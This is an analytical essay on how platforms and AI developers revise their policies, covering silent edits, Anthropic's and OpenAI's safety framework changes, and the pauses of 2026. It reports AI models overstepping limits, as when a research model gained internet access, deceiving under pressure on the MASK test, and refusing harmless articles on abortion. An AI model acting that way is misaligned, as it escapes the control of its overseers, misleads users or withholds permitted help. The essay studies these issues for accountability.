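Companies often leave people like these to discover changes for themselves. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) examined 14 changes by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the second half of 2025. The companies gave no advance notice of seven. For four of these, the only notice was the new text itself. LinkedIn did not announce a fifth, its use of American members' data to train AI, even in its privacy policy. Some of the silent changes, such as LinkedIn's ban on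 political advertisements, had little to do with weakening protection. But YouTube also removed colloidal silver, a liquid that sellers promote as a remedy, from its list of harmful substances.

The researchers picked the 14 examples to illustrate a classification, so seven out of 14 is not a rate. They also made at least one mistake, counting a YouTube change among those with at least 30 days' notice when, by their own dates, YouTube announced it only 15 days ahead.

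### Six edits

The table gives the wording before and after six edits, and how long each went unreported.

| Document | Before | After | Time until someone reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | Banned "military and warfare" uses | Bans harming people and developing or using weapons | 2 days |
| YouTube's hate speech policy, early 2025 | Protected "gender identity and expression" | Protects "Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation" | About 2 months |
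| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | Ruled out building AI for weapons | Promises human oversight and respect for international law | Same day |
| Anthropic's transparency page, early 2025 | Listed the White House commitments | Left them out | About a week |
| OpenAI's tax filing, November 2025 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | AI that "benefits all of humanity" | About 3 months |
| Instagram's help page, March 2026 | Offered encrypted chats | Gives a date on which they will end | Reported before the change took effect |

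These times are probably shorter than usual, because the table leaves out edits that nobody has noticed yet.

#### Anthropic and the White House commitments

In early March 2025, the Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House commitments from its Transparency Hub, a page for tracking its progress on such promises. The missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A separate commitment on AI-generated sexual images remained. Many readers suspected a political motive because Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January and revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

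Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the same thread that the edit was not "a change in substance", that Anthropic was working on a fix and that it still followed the commitments. By late August the page listed the commitments again, as the fourth of eight sets, and Anthropic also reported there that it was researching discriminatory outputs from its models.

Anthropic's conduct on bias research therefore doesn't seem to have changed, and the edit looks more like an accident than quiet abandonment. Anthropic also restored the text within six months. Finding out whether it kept all the commitments would require a cohort study. Anthropic now posts dated copies of the page, one for each half-year since the start of 2025. These help outsiders track changes, though a company could still delete a promise and restore it between two copies.

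#### YouTube and gender identity

The list of protected groups in YouTube's hate speech policy included "gender identity and expression" until at least 29 January 2025, but the next copy in the Wayback Machine, from 6 February, omits those words. The Advocate worked out these dates in *Advocates cry foul after YouTube quietly removes ‘gender identity’ from hate speech*, after User Mag, the journalist Taylor Lorenz's newsletter, first reported the change that spring. YouTube had also deleted an example of forbidden speech, the claim that belonging to a protected group is a mental illness that needs a cure, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules has trans rights* (2025).

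YouTube described the changes as routine "copy edits" and told The Advocate that its hate speech policies had not changed. The deleted example may have been redundant, because YouTube's *Hate speech policy* still forbids claims that people are mentally deficient or diseased because they belong to a protected group. But this rule protects transgender people only if moderators read "gender" to include gender identity, and the old wording made that reading certain.

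The transgender YouTuber Samantha Lux told User Mag that right-wing creators had become bolder on transgender issues, but one creator's impression can't establish that YouTube changed its enforcement. Before the wording changed, the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD had found in 2024 that YouTube lacked a clear rule against targeted misgendering and deadnaming (calling a transgender person by a name they no longer use).

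YouTube could have settled the matter by restoring the two words, which would have committed it to nothing new if its policy was the same. The words were still missing in July 2026.

LinkedIn made a similar edit in July 2025, though this one more clearly changed the policy's substance. Schneider (2025), in *LinkedIn removes hate speech protections for transgender individuals*, reports that LinkedIn deleted misgendering and deadnaming from its examples of prohibited conduct. Moderators might still punish both under LinkedIn's general ban on hateful content, but users who complain can no longer cite a sentence that names the offence.

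#### OpenAI and military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's rules for users banned weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. Two days later, The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed the military ban. OpenAI said it had rewritten the rules to make them clearer and more readable. It said it still did not allow anyone to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons, but that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

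OpenAI had joined that work in August 2023, while the ban was still in force, and its conduct changed much further after it revised the text. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

"Clearer" was a poor description of an edit that removed OpenAI's ban on military use, because it gave readers no hint that the Pentagon could now be a customer. OpenAI dropped the ban quietly and acknowledged the change only when a reporter asked two days later. There are good arguments for letting an army use a chatbot to find software flaws or handle its paperwork, which a ban on all military use would block.

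#### Google and weapons

In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to pursue four kinds of AI, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without this pledge. In an accompanying blog post, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI development. They mentioned the new principles but not the removal of the pledge. Bloomberg reported the deletion the same day, and when reporters asked Google about it, the company referred them to the blog post.

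Google's revision falls between an announced withdrawal and quiet abandonment, because the company announced it but left readers to discover the most important change, the removal of its 2018 pledge not to build weapons. The new promises of human oversight and respect for international law don't replace that pledge, because a company can keep both and still build weapons.

It is harder to tell whether Google's conduct changed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, but the old pledge had allowed military work that didn't involve weapons or the forbidden kinds of surveillance. To identify work that would have broken the pledge, an outsider would need to know how the Pentagon uses Google's models, and much of that is secret.

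#### Meta and encrypted messages on Instagram

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg set out a plan to bring it to all his company's messaging services, and Instagram later offered it as an option that users had to turn on. In March 2026 Meta wrote on a help page that Instagram's option would end after 8 May. Meta told reporters that very few people had used it and that anyone who wanted encryption could switch to WhatsApp.

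Here Meta changed the text and its conduct together and gave about two months' notice, so this was an announced withdrawal, although a help page is not a prominent place to announce one. WhatsApp is only a partial replacement, because it protects a conversation only if both people move there.

People who care about safety disagree about whether the change was for the worse. Encryption protects a journalist's source or someone hiding from a violent partner. It also prevents Meta from scanning messages for child abuse images and signs of grooming, so child protection groups had opposed it for years. Apple faced the same conflict over iCloud photos and chose encryption. A tracker that counted every removed safeguard as a loss would penalize Meta for a change some safety campaigners had asked for.

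#### OpenAI's mission statement

American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly tax return. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, filed in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, pointed out the missing "safely" in The Conversation in February 2026.

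Of the six edits, this is the weakest evidence of a broken promise. The new sentence closely matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so whoever filled in the form may have copied the standard version. The word "safely" also doesn't commit OpenAI to anything an outsider could check. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative because it followed a change in the company's conduct. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money from investors.

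### Changes in practice that leave the text alone

YouTube's most important moderation change in this period did not appear on its policy page. In mid-December 2024, YouTube gave its moderators new training material on videos in the public interest. The New York Times obtained the material and reported on it the following June. YouTube had not disclosed the change, according to the Times article, which The Star reprinted as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025). Moderators had previously left such a video up if no more than a quarter of it broke the rules. The new material raised that limit to half, according to Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*. YouTube justified the change by saying that what counts as the public interest keeps changing.

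The training material covered debates about gender, among other subjects. The new limit may well have mattered more to transgender users than the deleted words. Web archives would not have revealed it, and it became public almost six months later only because someone showed a reporter the documents.

Asking a company questions can sometimes fill this gap. In its safety framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it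 released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Google's wording had not changed, so comparing texts would not have revealed a problem.

### Inferring a policy from a model's answers

Researchers can also look for unannounced changes by asking an AI model the same questions repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that records which subjects chatbots refuse to discuss. It uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues, so the text stays the same. About every two weeks, the system sends each article to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek, with an instruction to repeat it, and records a refusal if a model declines.

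In September 2025, the models' refusal rates ranged from 1.2% of the articles for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's low rate is consistent with OpenAI's public statement that the model would refuse less often. Other changes came without any statement. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

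These percentages sound more dramatic than they are, since GPT-5's 20% was two articles. Chatbots also answer partly at random. GPT-4.1 refused 173 of the articles in some rounds and repeated them in others. Dai and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4.1 the article "Abortion", which it had started refusing, another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the text properly the other 12. It never refused an unrelated article about skilled workers.

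The repeat runs are fairly good evidence of a real change. If GPT-4.1 had already been 88% likely to refuse "Abortion", the chance of seeing no open refusal would have been 12% in one earlier round and about 1.4% in two (0.12 × 0.12). But the team did not have 100 runs from before the change, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The cause is even less certain. The researchers suggest a possible link to a bill against abortion pills that Texas legislators passed on 3 September, but say they can only speculate. An engineer might equally have adjusted a filter for medical instructions without thinking about abortion. The models' own explanations don't help much. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned the length of the text, yet it repeated hundreds of articles longer than one it had refused as too long.

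AI Watchman mostly catches models becoming too cautious, because it sends them harmless encyclopedia articles. To find out whether a company had quietly relaxed a safeguard against, say, giving instructions for making a weapon, researchers would have to keep sending requests that a safe model should refuse. Without the company's permission, they would risk losing their accounts.

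## Changes to the AI labs' safety frameworks

AI developers revise their safety frameworks openly. The larger ones number or date each version, and Anthropic also posts marked-up copies and a short description of most revisions. Outsiders can easily see that the text has changed, but they may struggle to understand the effect, because a framework is some 20 pages of defined terms and cross-references. Most readers can therefore miss the removal of a promise even when the company fully discloses the edit.

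### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic couldn't yet specify what ASL-4 should require, so it promised to define each level by the time its models reached the one before. That would stop it from building a dangerous model before deciding how much danger was acceptable.

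In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The company had not defined ASL-4 in the way it had promised, and by then it had dropped the promise in two steps.

The first step came in October 2024, with version 2.0. "ASL" had referred to both models and safeguards, but Anthropic redefined it to mean only safeguards. Strictly speaking, a model could then no longer "reach" ASL-3, which was the event that triggered the old promise. Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required a new argument each time to show that a model was far from any dangerous threshold. Anthropic listed both changes among the 11 in its changelog, but didn't say how they affected the promise about ASL-4.

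Anthropic took the second step on 31 March 2025, when it wrote on the last page of version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. For instance, a model might be far advanced in biology but weak at AI research. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

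That is a respectable reason, and Anthropic stated it seven weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4. But in its online summary of each version, Anthropic (2026) mentions only the new duty to reconsider thresholds, not the promise that this duty replaced. A reader of the summary would have thought that Anthropic had added a safeguard.

A journalist reported on the day of the release that the promise was missing, but then had to add that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change. Anthropic replied that it had described the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, and version 2.1 does include a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. However, the 2023 promise also covered the tests that would warn of such abilities, and Anthropic hadn't published those. It had disclosed dropping that part of the promise in the marked-up copy, where only a specialist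 was likely to look.

### A footnote about insiders

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed one footnote in what the company called "a minor revision". The policy's ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to protect its model weights from theft. The footnote had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer promised to stop a skilled employee acting alone from stealing a model.

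Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address didn't depend much on theft. It said large numbers of amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by getting around the safeguards on the public version of a model than by stealing a copy, and that only a few employees could steal one. Critics replied that outsiders couldn't check how few, because Anthropic hadn't published the number of staff with access to systems that handle the weights. Criminals also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing a model may not be able to stop hackers either.

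The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old requirement and had lowered it just in time. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some staff believed ASL-3 security meant protecting the weights even from technical employees with authorised access, while others had a lower bar in mind. He thought the higher bar was unrealistic in the time available. The new footnote adopted the lower one, but his account doesn't establish whether Anthropic ever broke the earlier rule.

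A company can change its safety framework late in good faith, because it learns the most about a risk just before it has to act and may then conclude that its old rule was too strict. But one purpose of publishing a framework is to let outsiders object, and eight days gave them little time.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of its lapses in following its safety policy, and it loosened two of the rules it had missed. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version of the policy allowed six months. Its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the old version required, and the new version dropped the figure. Few companies publish their failures, and Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, such as the poor quality of rushed tests.

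### The end of the promise to pause

The policy's most important promise was about what Anthropic would do if its safeguards weren't ready. Under version 2.1, it would first look for equally protective temporary measures. If none existed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security met the required standard. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

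On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards to the second category. The introduction to the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

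Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to do so if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has better protections, until its own catch up. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic seems to expect.

Anthropic announced this withdrawal and published its reasons the same day, but the announcement was not very plain. The word "pause" doesn't appear in it, and readers had to infer from phrases such as "more realistic unilateral commitments" that the old rule was gone.

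#### Anthropic's reasons

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, it had expected to be able to tell clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and these results were not firm evidence that the models could help someone build a weapon. Even a long laboratory trial left the matter unclear. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but wrote that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

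Karnofsky described how the old rule affected people inside the company. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on the new version. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would then need to protect its models from state hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years, and he didn't think Anthropic should pause alone. The people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold therefore knew that a "yes" could force the company to pause. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

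Karnofsky's testimony is valuable because it describes how a strict promise can corrupt the measurements that are supposed to trigger it, a harm that comparing texts could not reveal. But he was defending a change he had led, and the story supports his case. He also has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage, as one of his critics pointed out.

The account fits the idea of time inconsistency well. The promise brought Anthropic goodwill in 2023, when the burden of keeping it was far off. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company then withdrew the promise as that burden approached. Karnofsky denies that new dangers or new doubts about regulation prompted the revision, and describes it as repairing design flaws. His explanation and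 time inconsistency could both be true, since the flaw he describes was that the promise was about to become very burdensome.

Still, Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic build much stronger defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons. That work needed the cooperation of many teams with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a rule. Anthropic has promised to keep those defences or replace them with better ones.

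#### The critics' answer

Many of the objections appeared in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers debate. One commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause.

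Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what or who had relied on it. He also pointed out that such policies had contained escape clauses from the start. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had proposed one and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. Anthropic's own clause, in a footnote, allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

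The footnote is a weaker defence than it looks. When Anthropic explained version 3, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". So instead of invoking the escape clause, which came with duties, it used its general power to rewrite the policy. The board can do this at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of Anthropic's investors. Even outsiders who had read every footnote would have overestimated how firmly the promise bound the company.

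In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far Anthropic had benefited from people's reactions to promises it later broke. The Center for AI Safety warned of a vicious circle in *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. It said that Anthropic loosened its rules because its competitors wouldn't stop, and that looser rules speed up development, which gives competitors a reason to loosen theirs. GovAI, an AI governance research group, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

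Karnofsky also complained that people treat any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable, which makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. He has a point, since the withdrawal announced in February 2026 drew far more anger than the line on the last page of version 2.1. Another company could conclude that it should disclose such changes where few people will notice them. But many of the critics objected to the broken promise itself, and Anthropic can hardly expect them to drop that objection because it was open about the change.

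### One definition, several promises

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026. The table covers every version after the first.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer gaps between full tests, but a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests, but a new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Mixed |
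| 2.2 | May 2025 | No promise of security against sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause, but regular risk reports and published safety goals | Mixed |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
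| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewritten threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Hard to judge |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff need to see full risk reports, but Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Mixed |

Version 3.4 also contains an edit whose effects are hard to see. The threshold for automated research is met if either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic specified that the second condition isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose models had been improving ninefold a year, and human researchers alone could now manage only threefold, but AI tools make up the difference. The total is still ninefold, so the second condition isn't met.

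Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of a runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But the policy calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold, and the promises to delay and Anthropic's duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report both depend on that term. By narrowing the definition, Anthropic narrowed both promises without changing their wording, so a program that compares versions would mark the definition as changed but not the promises.

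Anthropic used to have to share the full version of its reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and now has to share it with at least 200 people. The company understandably wants to limit the spread of sensitive information as it grows, but fewer employees will be able to notice if the public version leaves out something important.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

The first edition of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was a test version that OpenAI (2023) described as "a living document". The company replaced it on 15 April 2025. OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

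Three changes drew most of the criticism:

- OpenAI stopped testing models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election.
- It no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models that have had extra training for a particular purpose.
- It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

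*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out the second change and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler was still glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. Other specialists praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards.

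The change on persuasion was an announced withdrawal. OpenAI said it would now handle the risk by restricting political uses and watching for abuse after release. An unaffiliated safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test in advance and less clearly dangerous than help with a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets criteria for the risks it tracks, including that the harm be measurable, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy, so slow damage to public debate might not qualify.

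However, monitoring after release can't fully replace testing, because it can catch people who misuse a model only once they have access to it. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-made disinformation, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive chatbots were becoming. The subject partly returned in May 2026 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules and includes a section on harmful manipulation.

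OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles Anthropic's old footnote. The critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". That's fair, although OpenAI did tell readers in advance which event might lead it to lower its standards. Readers get no such warning from a company that would do the same but doesn't say so in its framework.

OpenAI also kept a stricter rule than Anthropic did. If a model reaches the framework's highest level, "Critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

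In August 2026 an automated tracker, ConductAtlas (2026), recorded that OpenAI had removed the April 2025 framework from the featured items on its safety page and put newer material in its place. OpenAI had publicly applied the framework less than two weeks before the tracker recorded the change, so the removal does not by itself show that OpenAI was abandoning it.

### Comparing the rules with releases

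A company can also release a model that seems to violate its framework without changing the framework. To catch this, someone has to read the rule, find the test results and notice that they conflict.

xAI's framework made this unusually easy, because it contained a number. The company had published a draft, mostly placeholders, in February 2025 and a fuller version that August, six months after its own deadline. In the fuller version it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher.

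xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for writing code. If the framework contained no such exception, the company invented it after seeing the score. A coding model also often acts on its own, editing files and running programs, so a tendency to deceive may matter more there than in a chat window. xAI could argue that MASK measures lies in conversation and is simply the wrong test for a programming tool. It should then have written a different limit for such tools before releasing one.

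xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A limit with a number invites this. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way, so 49% would be no real evidence that the model lies less than half the time. Even so, an outsider could check the limit in minutes, which is more than most rules in these frameworks allow.

Google's rule was vaguer, since it required new evaluations after "a material increase in performance" without giving a number. When The Midas Project asked about the updated Deep Think, Google pointed to its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro and then to further tests. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think runs on a newer model. Even if it still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, it scored more than twice as high as that model on a reasoning test, which looks like a material increase. Part of the gap is expected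 because Deep Think spends longer on each question.

If Google did run further tests, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate the update, but outsiders did not have the results. For a week, they could read the earlier evaluation but had nothing comparable for the system people were using. Google DeepMind (2025) has since revised its framework again. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, adds a new type of capability level to track in some areas.

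OpenAI faced a similar dispute over the wording of its rules when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In all three cases the company interpreted its own rule after the fact, and no outside body had the authority to decide who was right.

### The pauses of 2026

Gallagher recounts that in 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors wouldn't tolerate the cost. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, while OpenAI kept its rule in place, but both companies stopped or delayed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's case suggests that a company that drops such a promise may still be willing to pause.

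#### OpenAI

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In OpenAI's framework, Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

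OpenAI's two-week pause in some training fell short of halting development. The company may still have followed its rule, because failing to rule out an ability is different from finding it, and because the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. To judge whether OpenAI complied, an outsider would need to know what safeguards it had specified and when.

The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the episode and new controls, such as a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. The framework's rule about halting depends on what a model can do, and this was a failure of containment, so OpenAI seems to have gone further than the rule required.

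#### Anthropic

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing that the company had slowed down. News reports emphasised two different measures. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the first and largest stage of training the next model.

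Anthropic did pause in November after deleting its promise to do so, which counts against the simplest version of the charge. It had also written in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But the old policy would have required a pause when a specified danger arose, lasting until Anthropic met a specified standard. In November, Anthropic decided for itself when to pause, for how long and what standard to meet.

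Anthropic had reasons besides safety. In an earlier essay, on 12 September, Amodei had called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all expressed support within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action and that voluntary restraint might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise their statements would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. By November Anthropic also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

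That pattern fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to hold off legislation. Amodei may still have been sincere, since he has warned about these risks for years and asked for laws in the same essay. But restraint that depends on political pressure may end when the pressure does, and a written rule is supposed to keep the restraint in place after that.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A short pause evidently needn't cost a company much, and may even reassure investors. This weakens the claim that any pause would be commercially disastrous, though it is little evidence about the pause Karnofsky had in mind, which might have lasted for years.

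Outsiders can therefore expect AI developers to pause sometimes, but they can no longer say in advance when Anthropic must pause. They also can't fully check the pause it has announced. They will see when Anthropic releases its next advanced model, but they will need its next risk report or an employee willing to talk to learn whether training waited until January and whether the security work was finished by then.

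## Counting kept, broken and vanished promises

Anthropic's promise to pause is one of the best-documented promises that an AI company has dropped, but one case can't show how often AI companies drop promises. A cohort study follows every promise in a group, so it can measure how often they are dropped and show what predicts it. Suppose companies drop 30 of 100 promises without a deadline and 10 of 100 with one. A researcher who followed all 200 could compare 30% with 10%, but one who collected only the 40 dropped promises could not tell whether deadlines made a difference.

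The best measured example comes from climate policy, where thousands of companies report on their promises every year by answering the same questions.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced what happened to the targets that 1,041 companies had set for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They used companies' answers to questionnaires from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. CDP asks each company every year whether it has an active target and, if so, how much of it the company has completed, so researchers can see when a company stops mentioning a target.

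The researchers kept only substantial targets, which ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. On average the targets called for a cut of about 24%. The researchers then sorted the companies by what they had last reported:

| Outcome | What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | It had reached the target, in 2020 or earlier | 633 | 60.8% |
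| Failed | It was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Disappeared | It stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 | 30.7% |

Of the 408 companies that did not report success, 78% had stopped mentioning the target. The true rate of disappearance may be higher than 31%, because Jiang and colleagues left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether. They also counted a company as successful if it met one target but stopped mentioning another.

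Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared from the questionnaire silently removed targets they were likely to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious targets for a later year. The researchers found no press release about any of the disappearances, but they read sustainability reports only for the companies that had missed their targets. Some of the 320 may therefore have explained the change in a report the team did not read.

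Some companies had absolute targets, which were promises to cut total emissions by a fixed percentage, so the researchers could use the companies' own emissions figures to calculate whether they would have succeeded. Of the companies whose absolute targets disappeared, 63.2% would have missed them. The other 37% or so would have met them, so they had no failure to hide. If 63.2% of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared would have missed them, that would add about 200 misses, raising the total from 88 to about 290 and the failure rate from 8.5% to 28%.

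The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

#### What failure cost the companies

The press reported on only three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of the 88 failures. Companies acknowledged the miss in 26 of these cases, and used plain words such as "failed" or "missed" in only 16.

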